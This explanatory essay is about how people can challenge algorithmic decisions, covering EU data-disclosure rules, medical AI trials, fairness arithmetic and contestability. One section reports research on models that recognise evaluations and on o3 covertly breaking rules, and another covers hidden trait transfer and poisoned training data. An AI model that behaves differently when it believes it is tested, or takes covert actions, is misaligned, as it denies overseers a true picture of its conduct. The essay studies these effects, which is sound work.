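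That does not prove the groups fared equally. A gap of eight points could easily be due to chance if the testers had used 50 people from each group, but probably would not be if they had used 200.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force paused its deployments after the Cambridge study and has since settled on a threshold of 55, at which it considers the system fair. The force adds that its past deployments showed no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. Like the constable's figures in the Bridges case, these results leave out the people the system failed to recognise. The force also does not normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, which it compiles from crime data and intelligence. Even if the software recognised everyone equally well, it would reproduce any bias in the decisions that put people on the list.

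### What disclosure rules reveal

An applicant can ask for a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset. YPAI's *EU AI Act Article 10*, a compliance checklist from a private company, says that a datasheet should cover why people created the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected, processed and distributed it. A good datasheet for the benefit check would state that the agency's past cases came from investigations rather than random audits. An expert could then ask about the missing applicants without seeing the case files. But a datasheet's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they may not know that their auditors overlooked more irregularities in one group.

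The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. The data rules in the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended by July 2026, require data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, one of the explanatory notes that accompany the Act, applies the same standard to labels. Developers must consider where the data came from, why personal data were originally collected, and what the data are supposed to measure. They must also consider the place and people the system is intended for.

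Article 10 specifically covers the kind of feedback that kept the agency's investigators in North. Developers must look for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Checking for bias may require sensitive information such as ethnicity, which privacy rules otherwise restrict. A new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, therefore lets providers use such information in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

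A challenger can cite these rules as a standard, but Article 10 does not itself require anyone to show her the data or the results of the bias checks. It also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". A developer could argue that 50 self-employed people in a dataset of 5,000 are enough, and she would need its test results to dispute that.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, require a different document, a public summary of their training content. Providers have had to publish one for each new model they put on the EU market since August 2025, and have until August 2027 to do so for older models (datos.gob.es, 2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the standard form as a "common minimal baseline". The form covers the provider, the model, the types of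 data and their overall size, among other things. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* presents it as a way to help people enforce rights such as copyright. The form also allows for trade secrets, according to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*.

| Means of disclosure | What an applicant could learn | What would stay hidden |
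|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How the agency collected and prepared its past cases | The cases themselves, and faults that its writers missed or left out |
| Article 10 | The standard that the developer had to meet | The data and the bias checks, unless another rule or a court order gives access |
| Public summary | The broad make-up of a language model's training data | Most individual items, and any letters the agency later used to adapt the model |

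The public summary would be more useful to a novelist who suspects that a company used her books than to an applicant whose letter the model has misinterpreted. It is too general to show whether the model was trained on many letters like the applicant's, or what it learned from them.

### Traits that readers cannot see in the data

Even complete access to the training data may not be enough to challenge a system. Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

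van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing any reply that was not a properly formatted list, they trained a student on 10,000 of the lists. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about pandas. They trained a second student on lists from a model that had received no such instruction, then asked both students about their favourite animal.

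The student whose teacher favoured pandas named pandas more often, although it had seen only numbers. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the student in the control group. A simple statistical test scored 0.53 at telling the two kinds of number list apart, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on chess moves had a similar but generally weaker effect.

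The results also varied widely. Students based on one model named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that favored those animals, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model.

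The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student, trained with a standard opening instruction, named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the testers included that instruction, but in only 13% when they left it out. The original model did so 9% of the time. These tests used models that anyone can download, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found their most reliable results with OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to its models.

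Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the two models starting out the same. As the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its internal settings move in roughly the direction that the preference moved the teacher's. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in a test between two different families of models. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work in which biases did pass between families, through a different kind of data, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them.

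*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported subliminal learning in models that process images. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight training tasks it examined, but also describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer. Specialists may therefore be able to detect hidden traits that someone simply reading the data would miss.

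Screening can fail in other ways too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers do not want. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same examples may do little harm in one training set and a lot in another, so checking each dataset separately can miss the danger.

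None of this gives an applicant much reason to worry about a scoring model made of decision trees and trained on audit results. But if the agency uses a language model to read letters, she can also ask which other models wrote its training text and what is known about them. She could not learn this from a datasheet that listed only the topics of that text.

### Whether clean data can justify a system

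Clean training data alone cannot justify a system. Accurate hospital records would not have corrected the American health-care algorithm's badly chosen target, and the game-playing agent learned the wrong lesson from good examples.

Bad data can be enough to condemn a system, depending on what is wrong with them. If the agency had no right to use the hospital records, good results do not give it that right. Poor coverage and unreliable labels, by contrast, are reasons to expect errors, and the agency can check whether those errors occur. Suppose it trained its model mostly on cases from North, then investigated a random sample of applications from both districts and found that the model worked equally well in each. The small number of training cases from South would then give an applicant from that district little reason to object to the model.

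The agency can give that answer only if its test cases don't have the same gaps as its training data. If it tests the model only on people it chose to investigate, neither the agency nor the applicant knows how the model treats everyone else. A challenger who can get only one set of records should therefore usually ask for the test data.

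## Challenging a system through its consequences

An applicant usually objects to what happens to people because the agency uses its model. Good test data don't show this, though they do show how often the model is wrong.

### What the evidence has to contain

Suppose the agency announces that it found 240 irregularities in the model's first year, up from 150 the year before. Both figures are correct, but the agency investigated 400 files in the model's first year, compared with only 250 chosen by caseworkers the year before. It found irregularities in 60% of the files in both years, so the whole increase may have come from investigating 150 more people.

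To find out what the model changed, the agency has to compare its results with what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to divide the applications randomly between the model and the caseworkers, allow each the same number of investigations, and compare the results. If the two groups are large, they will be alike in almost every other respect, so a clear difference in results probably comes from how the agency chose which applications to investigate.

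The agency also has to measure effects on people, because a model can be more accurate without leaving anyone better off. Here it has to record how much money it corrected and in whose favour, how long it suspended payments, and how many eligible people gave up their claims. It should report these results by group. If a model leads to 100 fewer needless investigations of employed applicants but 60 more of self-employed applicants, the total falls by 40 even though the self-employed are worse off. The agency has to keep measuring after a trial ends, because the rules, the applicants and the software may all change.

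An agency should do more of this when the stakes are higher. A letter asking someone to check two figures hardly needs a randomised trial, but the case for one is much stronger when a system can stop someone's income.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which images need a second reader. It involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. For a randomly chosen half, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The other half had standard double reading.

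Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*. The figures below come from summaries in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and a note by the medical reference service epocrates. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

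| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | – |

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. A screening method that misses dangerous tumours should lead to more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did.

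Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the table implies about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without. Among 53,000 women, the difference is only about a dozen cancers. Yet screening with AI found about 75 more cancers. Most of these would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, and some might never have caused any trouble. The position paper notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That interpretation is reasonable, but the trial measured screening performance and did not measure deaths.

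MASAI still meets most of the standard. The trial randomly assigned women to one kind of reading or the other, and compared the new kind with the care they would otherwise have had. Epocrates reports that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

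None of this evidence required an explanation of how the software scored a mammogram. But it supports only a procedure in which a radiologist reads every image, so a clinic that let the software clear the low-scoring images by itself could not cite MASAI in its defence.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In October 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported much larger gains in *Science*, from a different kind of study. Their system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of medical experts who consider possible diagnoses and ask for more information. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises (ICT&health, *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis*, 2026). The doctor or MAI-DxO began with a few facts about a patient and could then ask questions and order tests. One AI system supplied the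 answers from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

MAI-DxO got 83.2% of the journal cases right, and generalist physicians with reference materials got 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

This is better evidence of diagnostic skill than earlier tests provided. Those usually set multiple-choice questions, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), whereas doctors must diagnose real patients without a list of possible answers. But the study does not show that MAI-DxO would help an extra 47 patients in every 100, because nobody in it received any treatment. A correct diagnosis may come too late to matter, or may lead to the same treatment as a wrong one. The journal cases were also highly unusual, so they provide little evidence of how the system would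 handle patients with common complaints.

The comparison also differs from ordinary hospital practice, where a doctor who is stuck can ask a colleague. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians worked individually and that the study did not include specialist teams. Access to information made a large difference, since physicians without references solved only 22% of the journal cases.

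Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study would use real patients instead of simulated cases. But unless the researchers also record what happens to the patients afterwards, it will still only compare judgements, without measuring effects on patients' health.

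### A sepsis model that hospitals used before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported in its documentation that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure that Wu and Zhang used in their study of ID photos.

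Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, it caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even the 33% overstates how useful the model was, because doctors had already started treating many of those patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not been treated promptly by doctors. Of these figures, the 7% is the closest measure of what the hospital would have lost by switching the model off.

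One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly repeated what doctors already suspected. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

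Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site and on every measure, with scores between 0.82 and 0.92. The first version was a kind of weighted sum, which people could have followed if Epic had published it, but the second uses boosted decision trees, which are harder to follow. Outsiders could therefore establish, without access to the workings of either model, that the less interpretable one performed better.

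The second version still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's setting. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could produce a usable score. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model reduces deaths.

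Outside testing exposed a bad model, and a better version followed. But hospitals had relied on the first version for years, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

### Why groups cannot be equal in every respect

Comparing results by group raises a problem that better testing cannot solve. Suppose the 2,000 benefit applications come from two groups of 1,000, and that 300 applications in Group A and 100 in Group B contain an irregularity. The model flags 300 applications in Group A, 180 of them correctly, and 100 in Group B, 60 of them correctly.

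People whose applications were in order are almost four times as likely to face a needless investigation in Group A as in Group B. The rate is 17.1% in Group A (120 of 700 people) and 4.4% in Group B (40 of 900). The agency can still say that it treats the groups equally, because the model's precision (the share of flags that are right) and its detection rate (the share of irregularities it finds) are both 60% in each group.

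This follows from arithmetic and not from a flaw in the model. Take a group of *N* applications, and let *p* be the share with an irregularity. The model finds *pN* × detection rate of them, and these are its correct flags. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* applications that are in order gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

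The false positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 17.1% for Group A and 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 4.4% for Group B. If precision and detection are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags or detects no true cases.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, after a dispute about the reoffending tool COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker answered that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

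The agency could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter threshold for Group A and a looser one for Group B. With plausible numbers, the results might look like this:

| | A now | B now | A after the change | B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Right | 180 | 60 | 130 | 70 |
| Wrong | 120 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 65% | 44% |
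| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 43% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% | 10% | 10% |

The agency would still investigate 160 people needlessly, but it would find 200 irregularities instead of 240. It would ignore 100 people in Group A who each had a 50% chance of an irregularity, and investigate 60 more in Group B who each had a 17% chance. Those 60 could fairly ask why the agency had picked them over applicants it had much stronger grounds to suspect.

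The table doesn't show which column is fairer. Equal precision means that a flag is equally strong grounds for suspicion in both groups, which matters to an investigator deciding how to treat people. Equal false positive rates protect honest applicants, and matter more the harder an investigation is on the person investigated. If most irregularities are underpayments, the detection rate may matter most, because the people the model misses lose money. Someone has to decide which of these interests comes first, and officials who present that decision as purely technical are hiding the choice they made.

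Evidence can still make the choice less painful. If the agency learned that Group A's irregularities mostly come from a badly translated question, it could fix the form. That would lower *p* and shrink the gap without changing the thresholds. A more precise model would also help. With 90% precision and the same detection rate, the false positive rates would be 2.9% and 0.7%. Group A would still face almost four times the risk, but the difference would be about two people in 100 instead of 13.

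An auditor also has to choose a measure that can reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's ranking score across age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they associated with how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring about the rankings, but it does not show that false alarms were equally common in each group at the threshold a hospital used.

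### What tests can miss

Even a careful trial only shows how a system performed when researchers tested it. MASAI used version 1.7 of its screening software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that when researchers in Norway compared that version with version 2.1, the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, version 2.1 would have sent about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. The upgrade looks like an improvement, but it also changes how many images radiologists read twice and what they expect of a low score, so a clinic that installs it is no longer using exactly the procedure that the trial tested.

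A system can also change the evidence used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. The overall rate of sepsis did not rise after hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect less likely. A better test would have run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them. Deployers who want a good comparison should therefore arrange it before they rely on a system.

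Other harms never enter the records. Suppose 20 of the 160 people the agency needlessly investigates find the experience so humiliating that they withdraw their claims. The agency's accounts may show this as money saved. To discover the harm, someone would have to contact people who have left the system and ask why they left. An alarm that sounds often can also hurt patients it never flags, if nurses learn to ignore it, but a table of correct and incorrect alerts leaves those patients out.

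A further difficulty with language models is that they may detect when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the same kind of ranking measure used for the sepsis model, and people scored 0.92.

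Recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

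The 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that discarding the tests that the model's text identifies as tests would not remove every test that it had recognised, because its internal activity indicated recognition that it had not written down.

Suppose the city agency has a language model close files by itself, and the model wrongly closes 5% of the files it classifies as real but none of those it classifies as tests. If it detects 80% of tests, testers will see a failure rate of 1%. The agency would do better to have people re-examine a random sample of files the model has closed in ordinary work. They could expect to find about ten mistakes in a sample of 200. However, some applicants will have suffered from those mistakes before anyone finds them.

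For the agency's scoring model and the sepsis model, which cannot recognise a test, changed conditions and unrecorded harms are the more serious gaps.

### Whether good totals answer the person harmed

Even if the agency has all the evidence it could want, and the evidence is good, an applicant whose payments it wrongly suspended for six weeks may still object that other people's gains don't justify her loss. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society as if it were one person, who can balance her own losses against her own gains. The applicant can't do this because the gains went to other people.

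Consequentialists, who judge actions and policies by their results, reply that every alternative harms someone too. If the agency dropped the model and drew 400 applications at random, it would investigate about 320 people needlessly instead of 160. To find as many irregularities as the model does, it would need 1,200 random investigations, 960 of them needless. Each of those people could make the same complaint as the applicant. Consequentialists therefore argue that ignoring them favours the applicant who complained without showing any more respect for individuals.

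They can add that the model makes honest applicants in both groups less likely to be investigated than random selection would. Under random selection, each honest applicant has a 20% chance of an investigation. With the model, the chance is 17.1% in Group A and 4.4% in Group B, so honest members of both groups have reason to prefer it.

This is a strong reply to someone who wants random checks, but it depends on how much the applicant knows about herself. The 17.1% is an average, and a self-employed person who has just moved may be certain to get a high score, in which case she would have been better off with a random draw. The comparison also assumes that the agency must investigate 400 people. If it investigated only the 200 applications with the strongest grounds for suspicion, it would find fewer irregularities and trouble fewer honest people. Whether that is better again depends on how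 the two harms compare.

The disagreement is sharpest when a few people suffer severely so that many can gain a little. Suppose the check corrects 240 errors of $50 each, but one wrongful suspension leads to a family's eviction. A consequentialist would condemn the check as readily as anyone, because an eviction is far worse than $12,000 in small errors. But anyone who simply adds up gains and losses would have to accept the eviction if the check corrected enough of these errors, perhaps a million. Many critics would not accept it for any number of corrections.

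Consequentialists can give extra weight to severe losses, which moves that point further away without removing it. They can also point out that societies make such trades all the time, for instance by allowing lorries to deliver cheap goods although some lorries will kill people. The critic may answer that almost everyone benefits from the roads and shares their risks, whereas the benefit check puts its risks on people who need the money.

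The consequentialist and the critic both have reason to want the agency to keep paying people while it investigates them, and to compensate those it clears. If the suspensions prevent little fraud, ending them improves the overall outcome and also benefits the wrongly flagged applicant herself. The two would still disagree about a harm that the agency could neither prevent nor repair at a reasonable cost, because the consequentialist would ask whether the check was worth it overall, while the critic would ask whether the agency could justify it to the applicant who was harmed.

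## Whether a person can contest a decision without knowing how it was made

An applicant whose payments the agency wrongly suspended probably wants her money back first, whatever she thinks of the check as a whole. To get it, she has to persuade a reviewer that the decision about her was wrong. Whether she can do that without knowing how the model scored her depends on which decision she is challenging and what the reviewer has to decide.

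### What a challenge requires

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) classifies challenges by where they fail. People may get no reason for a decision, or a reason they cannot check. They may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or find that reviewers follow no published standard. They may win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not correct the record. A challenge must overcome all of these obstacles to succeed.

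| What the applicant needs | In the benefit check | Does it depend on the model's inner working? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying what the agency has decided, why, and how to object | Not for a benefit cut, but partly for being picked |
| The data | The form entries and outside records that the agency used | No, though someone must test the model to learn which entries mattered |
| A standard | The benefit rules, or the rule for choosing whom to investigate | Not for the benefit rules, but partly for the selection rule |
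| A reviewer | Someone with the power to change the decision | Only if the reviewer has to judge how the agency reached it |
| A remedy | Back payments, a corrected record or an end to the investigation | No |

Whether a person can contest a decision without knowing how it was made depends largely on the kind of review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) draws on Australian administrative law, which provides for both merits review and judicial review. A merits reviewer decides the case again on the evidence. If the agency cut the applicant's benefit because it thought she earned $1,400 a month, she can produce a pay slip for $1,000, and the reviewer can restore the benefit without looking at the system's score. In judicial review, a court asks whether the official decided lawfully, for instance whether an irrelevant fact influenced the decision. The court therefore needs some account of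 the original decision, and *Designing for Contestation* warns that an official who used an opaque system may struggle to write one.

An investigation is harder to undo, because an investigator may already have come to the applicant's door by the time she complains. She can still ask for compensation, or for a promise that the agency won't pick her again on the same grounds, but then it matters more what those grounds were.

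The reviewer also needs the authority to change what the person is contesting. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* distinguishes being able to object from being owed an answer. An institution that owes an answer must name someone who can change the disputed element, and that person must reply with reasons. For example, a complaint about a model's threshold should not go to a caseworker who can restore a payment but can't change the threshold.

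### Appealing to a standard outside the system

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed a way to challenge decisions without inspecting the model's inner workings. In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), they argue that a justification needs a norm, which defines a good result independently of the system, and evidence that the norm applies to the case. A challenge also needs a norm and evidence, but ones that count against the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the resulting tool, Algocate, as an interactive way to generate evidence for and against a decision.

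Suppose the city agency has published two rules. Under its recheck rule, it will not investigate anyone it has cleared in the past 12 months. Under its income rule, it will investigate anyone whose income has changed by more than 25%. If both apply, the income rule takes priority only when the change came after the clearance.

The model flags an applicant. She cites the recheck rule and submits a letter from March that cleared her. The agency cites the income rule and submits a report from her employer showing that her wage rose by 30% in January. Neither side mentions the model's score. Both rules apply, so the reviewer checks which one has priority. The recheck rule takes priority because the raise came before the clearance, so the agency has to end the investigation.

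The argument changes if the agency has only the score to rely on. The score comes from the system, so it can't serve as the norm. The agency would need a rule such as "investigate any application with at least a 30% chance of an irregularity", and would have to show that her application met it. If investigators had found irregularities in only 40 of 200 similar applications, the rate would be 20%, and the rule would not justify investigating hers. She can make this argument without knowing how the model works, but she needs the agency's records of other people's cases, and the two sides may disagree about which cases are similar.

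Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to implement, because someone has to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), which also proposes checking systems against formal rules, says this should work best when the rules are clear and depend little on facts about the outside world. The recheck rule comes close to meeting those conditions, but a reviewer would have to use judgement to apply a duty to investigate "proportionately".

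An applicant can invoke a norm only if she knows about it, which is one reason Kolářová and Schmude want organisations to provide justifications alongside explanations. A decision-level justification helps her decide whether to appeal. She may conclude from a system-level justification that an appeal would fail under the current rules and that she should object to the rules themselves. Kolářová and Schmude also want justifications to suit the relationship between the organisation and the reader, so an applicant and an engineer would get different documents.

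### When the challenger needs to know more

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) summarises a stricter view from the legal philosopher Claudio Sarra. Sarra holds that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance, which a person can't do without knowing both how the decision was made and why it is supposed to be right. In his view, the person also needs an official who will argue the case with them, not just a human somewhere in the process.

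Sarra is right about complaints about the process. If an applicant believes that the model picked her because of her ethnicity, the agency can't answer her by pointing to a good reason it could have had. Someone has to find out what affected her score. But if she complains only that the result is wrong, she may not need an explanation of the model, and having one may not help her much.

Suppose LIME indicates that a rejected borrower would have been more likely to get a loan if she had asked for more money. This seems absurd, and she might think it proves that the lender treated her wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, even if she is right that asking for more should not have helped and LIME approximates the model well, the conflict establishes only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case, so the decision about her could still be right.

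She may get stronger evidence by comparing models that nobody has opened. Suppose the agency trains 100 equally good models on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 60 of them flag her. Her recorded details either justify a flag under the agency's threshold or they don't. If they do, 40 of the models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 60 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. If *q* is the share of models that flag her, then

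chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

This assumes that her details are correct and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Models often disagree about people close to the threshold, so the result alone might not persuade a reviewer to overturn a decision. But it gives the agency a reason to have a caseworker read her file before anyone investigates her.

### What EU law lets a person find out

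An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor an adequate reason for withholding it. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

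According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling of 27 February 2025, a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The algorithm alone would not be a concise or intelligible enough explanation. It might be appropriate instead to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

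The company has to describe what it "actually applied", so it can't offer a plausible defence that it thought of afterwards. It has to explain its principles but doesn't have to justify them. But the court wants the explanation to help people challenge decisions, and a company that has to reveal a doubtful principle may soon have to defend it. The duty also requires much less than a full trace of the model's calculations, because a company can test the effect of different data without following them.

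If the company chooses which changes to report, it may choose ones that don't help. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited set of their own inputs. Stewart proposes a similar right, which people would exercise through licensed representatives in high-risk areas. An applicant could then find out what her score would have been with the correct wage.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not make a blanket exception to the right of access for trade secrets. The customer may therefore have to rely on a judge who has seen information that she has not.

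Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to learn an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It also covers some decisions that an official makes with the help of a high-risk system, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The main elements could include the official's own reasons, so the explanation may be closer to a justification than the one Dun & Bradstreet owes. Article 86 does not itself give anyone the right to have a decision changed. The GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention, although it doesn't set out a detailed procedure.

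### What makes a decision seem fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people that a bank had rejected a loan application from Kim, a fictional customer. They randomly varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether an employee stepped in when the system was unsure, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The explanation gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval.

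People rated the information Kim received as fairer when Kim was given an explanation, and explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings after setting aside the other factors. They rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could contest the decision, and the right to contest accounted for 14% of the variation in those ratings. Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on whether Kim had received an explanation. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Ratings of the procedure predicted people's overall sense of fairness more strongly (coefficient 0.87) than ratings of the information did (0.27).

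Even so, most participants doubted that Kim had much of a say. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Kim's options after the rejection | Kim has a voice | Kim can influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No way to contest it | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

The participants were judging a stranger's loan, and might have reacted differently if it had been their own. The evidence is also mixed, since Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

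In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) questioned 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday rental. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but, as of January 2024, had not deployed. All of them wanted to know why the system had picked them, and a list of weighted factors, with the street code at the top, didn't explain it. One participant asked to be told "the things I have actually missed."

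Participants who imagined that they had a licence could simply show it. Those who imagined that they had never rented out the home were in a harder position, because it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. Some participants wanted to question the system itself, but only in this second situation. A person without evidence of her own has to challenge the evidence against her, and she can say very little if the agency won't reveal its grounds. Many participants objected to having to prove their innocence at all, and one suggested that officials should discuss the reasons with people before sending a warning.

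### Whether challenges succeed

A process that seems fair may still leave mistakes uncorrected. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, and compared their outcomes with how much evidence the challengers had obtained. A challenge counted as a success if it led to a court victory, an official finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

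| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The table leaves out 48 cases that were still in progress. All six cases that failed with full access were against online platforms, which the US law Section 230 shields from liability.

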